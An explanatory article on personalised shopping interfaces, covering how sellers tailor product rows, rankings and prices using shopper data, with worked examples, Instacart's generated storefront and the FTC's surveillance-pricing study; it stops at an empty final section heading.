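# Personalised shopping interfaces and the information gap between sellers and buyers

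## What is a personalised shopping interface?

A personalised shopping interface is a shop page, app screen or menu whose content, order or layout an algorithm chooses for one user. Two people who open the same grocery app at the same moment can see different rows of products. One may see a row headed "Flavor builders for weeknight meals", and the other a row headed "Functional hydration, lower sugar". *A Cascaded Generative Approach for e-Commerce Recommendations* (Hasani, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives these headings as examples from a system at the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Previously, staff wrote each heading once, such as "Dairy", and any user might see it. The newer system writes headings for each user based on past purchases, signs of interest and the household's apparent dietary preferences, then fills each row with matching products.

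The company tried the system in an A/B test, which randomly shows visitors different versions of a page. Among hundreds of thousands of users, the generated pages raised the number of items shoppers put in their carts by 2.7% per page view and 1.0% per visit.

Online shops were personalising pages before they used language models to write the headings. *Algorithms* (2021), a paper by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), cites a 2018 European Commission exercise in which mystery shoppers visited 160 e-commerce sites and found that 61% of the sites personalised the order of search results. Walmart (2024) said it expected to launch a unique homepage for each shopper by the end of 2025.

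### What can differ from one shopper to the next

A seller can vary four things from person to person: which products appear, their order, how the page describes and lays them out, and the price or discount.

Shopping software usually selects products and orders them in two separate steps. *One Hierarchy, Two Systems* (2026), a technical paper on a shopping service that carries many merchants, describes rows of products with themes such as "Produce" or "Summer Grilling". A retrieval stage picks candidate items for each row, and a ranking model then sorts them for each consumer, using predictions of clicks, additions to the cart and purchases. A shopper who scrolls to the end of a row can still find the products ranked last, but not those that the retrieval stage left out.

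People tend to choose options near the top of a list regardless of relevance, price or quality, and according to the CMA this tendency is stronger on mobile phones. A product's position effect is the extra clicks or sales it gets only because of its place in the list. In personalised ranking, a seller uses data about the individual shopper to order the products but keeps prices the same for everyone.

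Product descriptions can also vary between customers. Amazon uses a language model to edit product titles for individual customers. If a customer who regularly looks for gluten-free products searches for "gluten free cereal", the model moves "gluten-free" to a prominent place in the title, even if the merchant had put it at the very end. The FTC (2025), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, reported in staff research summaries that companies can also use consumer profiles to change the wording and images on a page.

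Price, the fourth element, has the longest literature and receives the most public attention. Personalised pricing means charging people different prices for the same product based on data about them. Campaigners and many lawmakers call it surveillance pricing. *The Price is Right* (Spivack, 2026), a report for the US non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, explains that it most often takes the form of a discount. The FTC staff give the example of a pharmacy that sends discount codes to people who buy less often but not to its regular customers, because they would probably buy anyway. The regular customers therefore pay more, even though the list price is the same for everyone.

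A personalised shopping interface mainly tailors the arrangement of the page, meaning which products it shows, in what order, and how it describes them. Most documented personalisation is of this kind. In 2021 the CMA found that personalised rankings were widespread, while personalised list prices appeared to be uncommon. It suggested that this may be partly because firms expect customers to see openly different prices as unfair.

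Sources disagree about whether steering counts as a form of pricing. Steering means arranging a page so that a shopper buys what earns the seller or platform more, rather than what suits the shopper best. In a hypothetical case from the FTC staff, a shop's software profiles a customer as a new parent and puts higher-priced baby thermometers on the first page of her search results. This can lead her to spend more even if the price of each thermometer stays the same. *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (Capobianco, 2021), a presentation by an official of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), excludes such "price steering" from personalised pricing. However, the OECD's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026) treats steering as an example of price discrimination, the economists' term for charging buyers differently for the same thing. A separate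 FTC overview describes surveillance pricing as customising both prices and the selection of products. A law or statistic about "surveillance pricing" may therefore include or exclude rankings, depending on the definition it uses.

The FTC material has other limitations. The staff worked from documents that six companies, mostly suppliers of such tools, had produced in the first months of an inquiry that was not intended to focus on ranking tools. The thermometer and pharmacy cases illustrate what the tools could do, but they don't show that any shop did it. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which a second commissioner joined, Ferguson (2025) objected that the agency had rushed the summaries out.

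Many changes to a shop page are not personalised. A sold-out item disappears for everyone, and a delivery app may show breakfast to the whole city at eight in the morning. Hotel rates and air fares change with the season and the number of places left, which is called dynamic pricing. ABA Antitrust Source's *When Pricing Gets Personal* distinguishes dynamic pricing, where everyone who buys at a particular moment pays the same, from surveillance pricing, where two people can pay different amounts for the same purchase at the same time.

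The same test works for pages, but a page counts as personalised only if the differences between what visitors see come from data about them. In a plain A/B test, two visitors may also see different pages at the same moment, but the site assigns those pages at random.

Settings that the user chooses are different again, because a shopper who sorts by lowest price or filters for size 42 has picked the rule herself and knows what it is. In practice, chosen settings and inferences about the shopper overlap. Instacart's *Introducing Smart Shop* describes a feature that combines preferences such as high fibre with model-based analysis of a customer's shopping habits. The FTC staff also suggest that a company could treat sorting from lowest to highest price as a sign of a shopper's financial sensitivity.

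### How a sale divides the gains

Suppose a coffee machine costs the seller 60, is worth 100 to a particular shopper, and sells for 80. Her willingness to pay, the highest price at which she would buy it, is 100. She gains 20, the difference between what the machine is worth to her and what she pays. Consumer surplus is the sum of these gains over all shoppers. The seller also gains 20, the difference between price and cost. This is the margin, which businesses often state as a percentage of the price (here 25%). The sale creates a total gain of 40, which the shopper and seller split evenly at this price.

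Another shop might sell the same machine for 74, which would save the shopper 6 if she found it. Search cost is the time and effort she spends to find and inspect one more product. If she values that effort at 8, she is right to stay and pay 80. A page that shows her the right machine saves her that effort, but a seller who knows she will not look further can charge her somewhat more.

Bargaining power is the ability to obtain a larger share of the gains from a trade. Haggling was once ordinary in shops, and Spivack notes that uniform prices are a fairly modern custom, reputedly the work of American Quakers in the mid-to-late 1800s. On a shop page, the seller posts terms and the shopper accepts them or leaves, which economists call a take-it-or-leave-it offer. CORE Econ's *Unit 5 The rules of the game* uses the example of Bruno, who offers Angela an employment contract. In the extreme case,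 the side that makes the offer has all the power and can set terms that leave the other side no better off than with no deal. For the coffee machine, the seller would set a price of 100, or 99 to make sure of the sale.

The price normally stays at 80 partly because of the other shop and partly because the seller does not know that this shopper would pay 100. Charging everybody 99 would drive away shoppers who value the machine at 85 or 90. If the seller learns what she is willing to pay and can quote 99 to her alone, the seller's gain rises from 20 to 39 and hers falls from 20 to 1, without any negotiation. She may not notice, since she still pays less than the machine is worth to her.

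The page can change how the gain is split between seller and shopper without changing any price. Suppose the shop also stocks a fancier machine that costs it 65, sells to everyone at 95 and is worth 105 to our shopper. This sale also creates a gain of 40, but the seller gets 30 and she gets 10, which is 10 less than she would get from the plain machine. If the page opens with the fancy machine and puts the plain one several screens down, she has to search to recover that 10. She will not search if the time and effort are worth more than 10 to her, or if she has no reason to suspect that the plain machine is there.

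Companies that sell pricing and ranking tools advertise roughly similar but much smaller gains. Several told the FTC that their tools support revenue growth of 2–5%, and several claimed margin increases of 1–4%. These are the suppliers' own figures, and margins can rise because of lower costs as well as higher prices.

### Who arranges the page and who sets the price

In the coffee-machine example, one firm arranged the page and sold its own goods, as a retailer does. For example, PYMNTS's *Brunello Cucinelli Builds a Different Store for Every Shopper* (2026) reports that the Italian fashion house Brunello Cucinelli replaced its website in January 2026 with an AI system that builds a different shopping experience for each visitor.

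A platform arranges the page on which third-party sellers offer their goods and set their own prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) models a typical arrangement, in which sellers choose prices and bid for advertising positions while the platform collects advertising revenue and sets a commission rate. The platform therefore has an interest in sales that carry a good commission and in merchants who pay for prominence, but no direct interest in a high margin for the merchant. When the CMA investigated hotel booking sites, it found that the commission a hotel paid affected its place in the search results on some of them, and that the sites had not made this clear to consumers.

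Real firms mix these roles. Amazon sells its own stock alongside that of other merchants, and in the gluten-free cereal example it rewrites the title of a listing that may belong to another merchant. Spivack adds that the decision about how data should affect a price may lie with the retailer, an outside pricing tool or a marketplace.

The division of roles matters because a third-party seller can respond to the page. If the platform changes who sees a product, it changes the seller's demand and therefore its most profitable price. *How to Mismatch Consumers* (2026) shows that, in its model, a platform can benefit consumers more overall by showing some of them only products they like less than by showing everyone their favourite. Losing those buyers can push a seller to cut its price. In a simple example with a single product, hiding it from some consumers raises total consumer surplus from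 0.125 to about 0.134, or about 7%. The excluded consumers lose and the others gain from the lower price, although the paper also describes policies under which no consumer expects to be worse off. The mechanism requires a seller who sets the price separately from the platform, so it doesn't apply where a retailer controls both page and price.

### What is in dispute

The first argument for personalised pages is that they save shoppers from searching. Few people want to look through tens of millions of grocery items, and any page has to put something first. The OECD counts offers that fit a consumer's needs among the benefits of personalisation, along with access for people who could not otherwise have bought. One layout may also not suit everybody. In *Market User Interface Design*, Seuken, Parkes and colleagues ran laboratory experiments on how the display of choices affects decisions.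 They found large differences between users in how rationally they chose, and proposed interfaces to suit each individual's needs and abilities. However, an interface they had optimised automatically for a mathematical model of user behaviour performed worse than the standard one, because the model left out position effects, among other things.

The case against personalised shopping interfaces starts with the fact that consumers often do not know how a firm has tailored the offers and rankings they see. This makes it hard for them to compare alternatives or notice that other people are treated differently. The OECD warns that firms may use this advantage to exploit common biases and a particular person's circumstances. Its note adds, and economists accept, that as personalised prices approach each buyer's willingness to pay, the market becomes more efficient because more worthwhile sales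 take place, but the gains pass from consumers to firms.

A platform's choice of which product to display prominently can, in theory, help or harm the consumer. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026) models a platform that earns a higher commission on some products than on others. Depending on the consumer's initial beliefs, prominence can save her further search by directing her to a product she is glad to buy immediately, or it can draw her away from the product that is probably the better match.

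The two effects can also occur in a single purchase. The shop, knowing our shopper's habits, might show her a third coffee machine that she would never have found. It costs the shop 70, sells at 100 and is worth 125 to her. She gains 25, compared with 20 from the plain machine, and the shop gains 30. Both are better off, and the seller's share of the total gain has risen from a half to about 55%. Whether this is a good result for her depends on whether one looks at her gain of 25 or at the seller's share. A count of items added to carts, such as the one Instacart reported, would be the same for this sale as for the one in which the page led her to the fancy machine and left her 10 worse off.

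## How is a page built for one shopper?

Software usually narrows a catalogue of tens of millions of items to one phone screen in four steps. It first retrieves a set of candidate products. A model then scores each one for this shopper, and the software sorts them by score. Finally, it assembles the page by choosing which rows of products appear, in what order and under what headings.

In the usual arrangement that Hasani and colleagues describe, staff write the headings, and ranking models order the page's sections and the products within them to do well on a fixed set of business metrics. These models are typically "pointwise", meaning they score each product without regard to what else is on the page. Because different staff write different sections, the page can be a jumble that shoppers have to scroll through.

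Retrieval has to be fast, so it relies on rough tests, such as whether a nearby store stocks the item and whether it resembles something the shopper has bought. Scoring uses more data about her and can combine her interests and the seller's into a single number.

### A scoring rule

A simple rule shows how that can happen:

score = probability of purchase × (a × value to the shopper + b × margin)

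The probability is the software's estimate of how likely this shopper is to buy the product if she sees it. Value to the shopper is what she gains from the sale, and margin is the seller's gain. The company chooses the weights a and b. Only their ratio affects the order, because doubling both weights doubles every score. The company can therefore keep a at 1 and change only b.

The software might estimate that our shopper has a 10% chance of buying the plain coffee machine from the previous section, a 9% chance of buying the fancy one, and a 5% chance of buying the one she would never have found by herself, which comes from a brand she doesn't know. The last figure is low because shoppers like her have rarely bought that brand.

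| Machine | Chance of purchase | Her gain | Margin | Score, b = 0 | Score, b = 1 | Score, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10% | 20 | 20 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Fancy | 9% | 10 | 30 | 0.90 | 3.60 | 6.30 |
| Unfamiliar | 5% | 25 | 30 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 4.25 |

Changing b reorders the page even though the prices, the machines and the shopper stay the same. When b is 0, only the shopper's interests count, so the plain machine comes first, the unfamiliar one second and the fancy one last. When b is 1, the fancy machine ranks above the unfamiliar one. Once b passes about 1.6, the fancy machine comes first.

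The unfamiliar machine would leave her best off and earns the shop as much per sale as the fancy one, but it drops to last place as b rises. When b is 0, her larger gain from it makes up for its low chance of selling. As the margin counts for more, that advantage shrinks, because the two margins are equal and the fancy machine is more likely to sell. The unfamiliar machine would also come last if the shop ranked by probability of purchase alone. Ranking by what people are likely to buy is therefore not the same as ranking by what is good for them, even when the ranking ignores the seller's margin.

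In practice, a shop cannot observe the value to the shopper, so it has to use something it can count instead, such as clicks, additions to the cart or repeat visits. On a platform, the commission replaces the margin. A delivery app could use the same rule to order the dishes on a menu, with the restaurant's margin or the app's commission as the last term.

A high b isn't necessarily the most profitable choice, since a badly matched product at the top of the page may not sell at all. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue*, an older study of hotel search, combined a statistical model of about one million sessions on the travel site Travelocity with randomised experiments. It found that ranking hotels by their value to the consumer can significantly increase the search engine's revenue. The study does not rule out that giving some weight to margin would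 have earned even more.

### What a higher place is worth

The order of products matters only if shoppers respond to it, and their response is hard to measure. A shop normally puts its most suitable products at the top, so a product there may get more clicks because of its position or because it is better. Ordinary sales records cannot separate the two effects.

The travel site Expedia made it possible to avoid this problem by showing some visitors hotels in random order. *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* (2026) describes Expedia records from a 2013 data-mining competition. They cover about 10 million appearances of a hotel in a search result, and in roughly 30% of the searches the order was random. In those searches, the hotels in first place were on average no better than those in tenth, so any difference in clicks between the two places must come from the places themselves.

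Ursu's *The Power of Rankings* (2018) used Expedia's experiment to measure the effect of a hotel's position in the list. Position changed which hotels people opened, but not whether they booked a hotel once they had opened it. Using a model in which people inspect hotels one after another, Ursu estimated the average position effect at $1.92. This is small compared with the price of a hotel night, and lower than earlier estimates, which were made without experimental data.

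For the coffee machines, this would mean that moving the fancy one to the top makes our shopper more likely to look at it and less likely ever to look at the plain one. It would not make her like the fancy one any more. The result may not carry over to every kind of shop. People inspect a hotel before they book, but in a grocery app a shopper can often add milk to her cart straight from the row, so looking and buying are almost the same act.

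The 2026 paper includes a simple way to account for position, which is to multiply each product's own attraction by a factor for its place on the page. Suppose the factors for the first three places are 1, 0.6 and 0.3 (invented numbers), so that the fancy machine's 9% chance of a sale falls to 2.7% in third place. With the order that suits the shopper (b at 0), the shop can expect a margin of 3.71 per visit and she can expect a gain of 3.02. Changing only the order of the machines, to the one for b at 2, raises the shop's expected margin by 17% to 4.35 and lowers her expected gain by 18% to about 2.48.

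Position effects also distort what the software learns. If it treats every click as a sign of quality, products that start near the top collect clicks, look better than they are and stay there. The unfamiliar coffee machine looks worse than it is because few shoppers see it and click on it. Random ordering corrects for this, but some visitors then get a poorly sorted page. *Learning in Position-Aware Multinomial Logit Bandits* is about a compromise called a bandit algorithm, which tries out different arrangements while the shop is open and moves towards the ones that work best.

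### Instacart's generated storefront

Instacart's 2026 system changes the way the company retrieves products and assembles the page, and leaves its existing ranking models in place. Hasani and colleagues define the storefront for a user u as an ordered list of m rows:

H_u = [(t_1u, s_1u), (t_2u, s_2u), …, (t_mu, s_mu)]

Each t is the theme of a row, which also serves as its heading, and each s is the set of products in that row. A "Flavor builders" row, for instance, might hold a set of sauces and spices. The aim is to find the storefront that maximises a quantity they call page-level user utility:

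Y_u(H_u | c_u, P, B)

Here c_u is what the company knows about the user, P is the catalogue and B is a set of constraints.

In this formula, Y replaces the bracket in the scoring rule. Hasani and colleagues say that Y has several components and balances short-term and long-term engagement, but not how much of it is value to the shopper and how much is value to the company. Long-term engagement gives the company some reason to care whether customers are satisfied, because unhappy ones leave, but it still measures how much people use the service. The constraints in B cover loading speed, business requirements and policy, and the examples given are "specific growth objectives" and brand compliance rules. Commercial aims can therefore shape the page as constraints, even though the quantity to maximise is called user utility. Price and margin do not appear in the definition.

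The system the company built starts with the headings and works down to the products. The company also considered a more radical design, in which a model would generate the list of products directly and then sort them into groups. It rejected this for the storefront because the catalogue is huge and changes often, and because such a model would be slow and expensive to run.

First, a large language model reads the information about the user and writes the themes for the whole page, a short description of the kind of shopper, and product ideas for each row. The next model works from these notes, so it does not have to read the raw purchase history. If the first model fails or produces poor output, the system uses fixed rules instead.

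A second language model turns each theme into keywords that the shop's retrieval system can use. Keywords from the company's own product classification worked best. There are 300,000 possible keywords, too many to give the model each time. The software therefore converts the product ideas into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when their meanings are similar, and gives the model only the nearest keywords to choose from. This reduced the cost of running the models by 15–20%, and it keeps the model from choosing keywords outside the classification.

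A filter then removes rows whose themes are too similar. A much smaller model tests whether the products in each row fit the heading, and the system drops rows that fail. A large model labelled the examples used to train this smaller model, and people partly checked them. The small model agreed with the reference labels more than 90% of the time, at less than 1% of the cost of using a large model for the same test. The test covers only relevance to the heading, so a row of sauces would not fail for being overpriced.

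Finally, the system stores the themes and keywords, and the company's existing ranking services fetch them when the user opens the app. These services can reorder the rows and the products before the page appears. The language models therefore determine each row's theme and which kinds of product are eligible for it, while the older models determine the final order.

Before trying the system on customers, the company had language models rate the pages for a random sample of thousands of users. With GPT-5 writing the keywords, 93% of the first five products in each row were relevant to the row's heading, compared with 82% on the existing pages. A far smaller model the company had trained to imitate GPT-5 reached almost 92%. The share of keywords relevant to the user's profile was 98.0% on the existing pages, 98.5% with GPT-5 and 97.7% with the small model. By these measures, the products fit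 their headings much better, but the rows were not much better matched to the user. Retrieval also found fewer products per row, about 16 on average, down from 18.

The A/B test used GPT-5 for both writing steps. Cart additions rose 2.7% per page view and 1.0% per visit. A visit can include several page views, so if both figures count the same views, the gap implies that people looked at about 1.7% fewer pages per visit. That would fit with shoppers finding what they wanted sooner, though the test did not measure this directly. The items in the carts also matched people's past orders 2.3% more closely. Rows of fruit, dairy and snacks did best.

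Both results are unlikely to be flukes (p = 0.0001 and p = 0.01), and they come from real shoppers' steps towards a purchase, which are better evidence than ratings by a model. But they don't show whether shoppers went on to buy the items or were better off for it.

Hasani and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the system. Training a small model to imitate a large one can make it favour common themes over unusual tastes, which works against personalisation. Very specific keywords may find too few products to fill a row. If the first model misreads the household, the mistake affects every later step.

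### Deciding whether to insert a row

Instacart tested entire pages on its customers. Testing every possible row in every position would take an enormous number of such experiments, so Walmart has looked for a way to predict the results. *Language Models for Page-Level Layout Decisions in E-commerce Search* (Joshi, Song and Zhai, 2026) studies what happens when a shop interrupts a list of search results with a sideways-scrolling row of other products. On the phone layout it describes, such a row is about one and a half times as tall as an ordinary result. The row may show shoppers something they would have missed, or it may just get in their way.

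One study used 11,000 searches from one week of traffic on Walmart.com, each with exactly one inserted row. It counted a search as a success if the shopper added something from the row to her cart, and as a failure if she ignored the row and added something from further down. It discarded searches where she did neither, because she might not have scrolled past the row. The sample had equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right half the time.

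The simplest method was to describe the page to a language model, Mistral-7B, and ask whether the row improved it. The model answered yes every time and so scored 51%. Asking it to rate six things first, including relevance, repetition and interruption, raised accuracy to 59%. A classifier trained on those ratings and a few facts, such as the row's position, reached about 66%. The best method was right 77% of the time. It converted the description of the page into an embedding and trained a small network to predict the label from that, without asking a model to judge the row.

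The description covers the search words, the products and the row's position, but nothing about the individual shopper. The method therefore predicts whether a row suits a search rather than a person. A company could add personal data, but this study used none.

The labels are the more important limitation. Joshi and colleagues treat an addition to the cart as a sign that the row provided value, but their labels, like Instacart's count, don't show what the shopper would have done without the row. The discarded searches include those in which people gave up and left, where an annoying row may do the most damage. A network trained on these labels learns to recognise rows that people buy from, whether or not the rows serve them well.

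### From single rows to whole pages

In October 2024, Walmart announced plans to go well beyond personalising single rows and give each shopper a unique homepage. These homepages depend on what Walmart calls its Content Decision Platform. One part of the platform uses AI to "understand the customer" and another predicts what type of content she would like to see. Walmart was already using the platform in some areas of its website, and planned to use the underlying technology for personalised product recommendations in Canada and Mexico.

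The fashion retailer Revolve personalises the page when a shopper arrives from an advertisement. According to PYMNTS's *Revolve Lifts Revenue per Visit By 50% With AI-Personalized Landing Pages* (2026), people who clicked on an ad used to land on the same brand or category page whatever the ad had shown. AI now builds a page for each click. In A/B tests of image and video ads, revenue per visit rose by 50%, the share of visits that ended in a purchase by 30%, and the return on advertising spending by 60%.

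These are the retailer's own figures, and they are far larger than Instacart's. Some of the difference is probably due to what the new pages were compared with. A visitor who clicks on an ad showing a green dress and lands on a general page of dresses has to look for it. Putting that dress first would be a large improvement, and it requires knowing only which ad she clicked. Instacart, by contrast, compared its new pages with ones that its ranking models had already tuned.

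In the Revolve figures, 30% more visits end in a purchase and revenue per visit rises by 50%, so revenue per purchase must rise by about 15%. Shoppers may have bought more items or more expensive ones, and the difference matters to a shopper who wants to know whether the page serves her interests.

The gain applies only to visits that begin with those ads. Revolve (2026) told investors that company-wide net sales in the second quarter rose 12% from a year earlier to $347 million, while the average order was almost unchanged at $299. It attributed most of the underlying improvement in its gross margin to a different use of data, recalibrating the algorithm that sets markdowns.

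Brunello Cucinelli has gone furthest in doing away with the fixed page. Its new site, Callimacus, opened in Italy, the UK and the US on 21 January 2026. Bottomley (2026), in *Brunello Cucinelli launches new AI enabled e-commerce platform*, describes a website without conventional pages, developed by Solomei AI, a small research centre. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Luxury and technology* adds that several AI agents work out what a visitor is looking for and compose what they see in real time. The system runs on top of a shop's existing stock and payment software, so other retailers could adopt it without replacing that software.

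The production studio that built the site says the site follows a visitor's browsing and recognises intent without collecting personal data, PYMNTS reports. If so, it responds to what a visitor does during the visit, whereas Instacart's system starts from a record of what the household has bought. The seller can still learn a good deal about an anonymous visitor, for example if she goes straight to the most expensive cashmere.

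Giovanne Bordone, who teaches fashion marketing at London Metropolitan University, told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the launch was "an innovation but certainly not a disruption". He said it was too early to tell whether it would change luxury e-commerce or remain a refined marketing tool for one brand's customers.

Instacart's models fill in a layout that people designed. A model can also write the whole page, including the layout, buttons and pictures. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google that does this for any request a user types. The model receives detailed instructions, along with tools for searching and making images, and writes the code for a complete web page. Other software then corrects common faults. The paper's examples include a lesson on fractals and a memory game, but no shop.

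Human raters compared these pages with other responses to the same 100 or so requests. They preferred the generated page to a standard chatbot answer 83% of the time. They preferred pages made by professional web developers to the generated ones in 50% of cases, preferred the generated ones in 35%, and had no preference in the rest. Output errors affected 29% of pages with Gemini 2.0 Flash and none with the newer Gemini 3.

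Speed is the main obstacle to using this in a shop. A page could take a minute or two to generate, though the raters did not have to wait because they saw pages prepared in advance. Letting people start on a half-finished page cut the delay by about half, which is still too long for a simple purchase. Instacart avoided any noticeable delay by generating and storing its themes and keywords in advance. A retailer could do the same with entire pages, more easily for regular customers, whose habits it already has on record, than for strangers.

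## What does the seller know that the shopper does not?

When our shopper opens the page of coffee machines, the shop knows more about the machines than she does, as sellers always have. It also knows how its software arranged the page, and it can estimate what she would pay, how she will react and what other arrangements would have sold. These estimates come largely from records of behaviour.

### The product

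George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* is the standard account of what happens when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Its example is used cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are worth 2,000 to a buyer and half are worth 1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer no more than the average, 1,500. An owner who values a good car at 1,800 keeps it, so the cars left on sale are mostly bad, and buyers lower their offers. Good cars disappear from the market, although a buyer who could recognise one would have paid 1,900 for it.

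An online retailer learns about a product's quality from returns, repair claims and complaints. The shopper has a description, some photographs and other people's reviews. Free returns and long guarantees narrow this gap, partly because they are expensive to offer on a bad product, so offering them suggests that the product is good. On a platform, the third-party seller knows what the product is made from, while the platform can see how many buyers returned it.

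A retailer may also know how well a product suits a particular kind of buyer. A 4.2-star rating averages the scores of people who make one espresso a day and people who make twelve. The retailer can check how often households like our shopper's returned the unfamiliar machine, so it may predict better than she can whether she will like it. Whether that helps her depends on how the retailer ranks products.

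### The shopper's willingness to pay

Buyers used to have an advantage of their own, because each knew what a product was worth to her and the shopkeeper had to guess. Suppose that of 1,000 people who look at the plain coffee machine, 400 would pay up to 100 for it and 600 would pay up to 80. The machine costs the shop 60, there are no rival shops, and everyone pays the same price. The shop would make a total margin of 16,000 from 400 sales at 100, or 20,000 from 1,000 sales at 80, so it charges 80. The 400 keen buyers, including our shopper, each pay 20 less than they would have been willing to pay.

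Economists call that 20 an information rent, a gain people keep because they know something the other side does not. The shop cannot recover it by asking buyers what they would pay, because a keen buyer has good reason to say only 80. Any scheme that relies on buyers to reveal their valuations must leave them at least as well off as if they had lied, which is called the truth-telling constraint. *The Design of Monopoly Information Broker* (2025) models a platform that advises retailers on what to offer each consumer and at what price. If the platform already has the data, it does not need to ask, so the constraint disappears. Privacy protection restores the constraint, but in the model it does little for consumers who are nearly indifferent between the retailers.

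The shop can take much of the rent without being certain of anyone's valuation. Suppose 60% of the keen buyers watch the machine's video without first sorting by price, and only 20% of the others do. That makes 240 keen buyers and 120 others, so a visitor who does this has a two in three chance of being keen. If the shop quotes all 360 a price of 100, it earns a margin of 9,600, compared with 7,200 at a price of 80. With these numbers, the higher price earns more whenever the shop is more than 50% sure that a visitor is keen.

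The 240 keen buyers who watched the video lose their information rent, and the 120 other shoppers who watched it leave without a machine they would have bought at 80. The 160 keen buyers who did not watch it keep their rent, because the shop cannot tell them apart from the 480 others who also did not watch. Even a shop that charges everyone the same price can use its guess about who is keen to decide which machine to show first.

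### The pages she never sees

A shopper sees one version of the page, while the seller has the ranking rule, the products it left out, and records of what people did on many other versions. The shopper could compare her screen with a friend's, but she could not tell from the differences whether the software had ranked products by her tastes, by profit margin or at random.

A company can estimate how people would have responded to pages it never showed them. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Netflix, used the records of two million US users to model what people would have watched with other recommendations. They estimated that engagement would have been 12% lower if the homepage had recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and 16% lower if it had recommended titles at random. They checked the model with an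 experiment that randomly changed the mix of recommendations. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated closely with what happened (0.86).

Zielnicki and colleagues also examined why people who are recommended a title are more likely to watch it than average users who are not. About 51% of the difference arose because the software picks people who were already inclined to watch. Another 7% came from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone, and 42% from its extra effect on the people the software picks. Users could not work out these shares from their own homepages. Netflix charges a flat subscription, so the study does not bear on prices, and the researchers make no precise claim about what the recommendations are worth to users.

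Even Netflix cannot observe what one person would have done on a different page at the same moment. It has to infer that from what other people did.

### Predicting a shopper from people like her

*The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) describes how records from data brokers, companies that collect and sell consumer data, can be used to predict what a consumer wants to buy now and what she is likely to buy later. The predictions come from comparing her profile and purchase history with those of other people in the database. A/B tests also show how people respond to the page itself, because the tests assign pages at random.

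Suppose a shop shows half its visitors the plain coffee machine first and the other half the fancy one. It then looks separately at people who arrived after searching for espresso beans. The numbers are invented, and the margins are 20 and 30, as before.

| Visitors | First on the page | Plain machines sold per 100 visitors | Fancy machines sold per 100 visitors | Shop's margin per 100 visitors |
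|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for beans | Plain | 8 | 5 | 310 |
| Searched for beans | Fancy | 5 | 9 | 370 |
| Everyone else | Plain | 6 | 2 | 180 |
| Everyone else | Fancy | 4 | 2.5 | 155 |

A new visitor arrives with no account or purchase history, and the shop knows only that she searched for espresso beans. That is enough for the shop to show her the fancy machine first, although most other visitors will see the plain one first. If bean searchers value the machines as our shopper does, gaining 20 from the plain one and 10 from the fancy one, then for every hundred visitors this page earns the shop 60 more and leaves the visitors 20 worse off in total.

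The shopper has disclosed almost nothing. The shop's prediction relies mostly on data from the other people in the test, which she cannot withdraw. The shop learns little about her as an individual from it, since 86 of every 100 people who search for beans and see that page buy neither machine. But the shop chooses pages for thousands of visitors and only has to be right on average.

With enough data, sellers do not have to pick out groups such as bean searchers by hand. Netflix trains a single model on data from all its users to estimate each person's tastes from their own viewing history. Because the model is shared, it can make a first estimate for a new viewer from a few choices.

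Some people are easier to predict than others. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) measured how much of each user's history a recommendation system could discard and still perform 99% as well. The amount varied widely, even among Netflix users whose histories were about equally long. One suggested explanation is that people with varied, unusual or fast-changing tastes need longer histories than people with mainstream ones. If so, withholding data does least to make shoppers with mainstream tastes harder to predict.

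### What the FTC found in 2025

The FTC's study of pricing intermediaries describes the data behind such predictions. These intermediaries supply sellers with tools and advice for setting prices and targeting customers. For the initial findings of January 2025, FTC staff used documents from six of them: Mastercard, Accenture, PROS, Bloomreach, Revionics and McKinsey.

Some of the tools can record very small actions, such as whether a visitor highlights a product's name, how far down she scrolls, and how much of a video she watches. They can also collect her device type, language settings and IP address, which gives a rough location. Items she leaves in the cart may be clues to her intentions or finances. In one hypothetical case, a visitor to a betting site moves the cursor towards the button that closes the tab, and the site responds with a pop-up of popular sporting events. In another,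 a customer orders infant formula with fast delivery, and the retailer infers that she is a rushed parent who may care less about price.

Some tools can merge all this into one profile, linked to a browser cookie or to the email address she gives at checkout. What she does at a touchscreen in a store can then affect the promotions she sees weeks or months later. Sellers can add records from loyalty schemes, booking systems, customer support and data brokers, although they seem to often rely on their own customer data.

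The study was about prices, but its findings also cover tools that can rank products by popularity, available stock, signs of the shopper's interest, and profitability. Profitability is the margin that b multiplies in the previous section's scoring rule, so at least some suppliers offer tools that let a retailer set b above zero. The findings don't show how many retailers do so.

They don't show how common personalised prices are either. The FTC said in its press release that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set tailored prices, but the staff document gives no figure for how often. Its examples are hypothetical because the agency releases information from such studies only in aggregated or anonymous form. The intermediaries together had at least 250 clients, but these included wholesalers and manufacturers that sell to other businesses, and some of the tools set prices for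 whole stores. Some of the companies objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices. The documents did not always explain how a tool made its inferences, and the staff had not finished studying the effects on prices.

The commissioners voted 3–2 to publish. Ferguson, one of the two dissenters, had supported the study itself. The FTC still describes the study as under way on its overview page.

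The agency, which Ferguson now chairs, has turned from the suppliers of the tools to the companies that deal with customers. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies to provide information on personalised prices and pay. Two months earlier it had proposed a policy on undisclosed personalised pricing, as Hong (2026) reports in *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of 'personalized pricing'*. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) lists the nine as JetBlue, Delta, United, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. Their answers may show how common personalised prices are, but they may reveal less about rankings, which are again not the stated subject.

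### What the data misses

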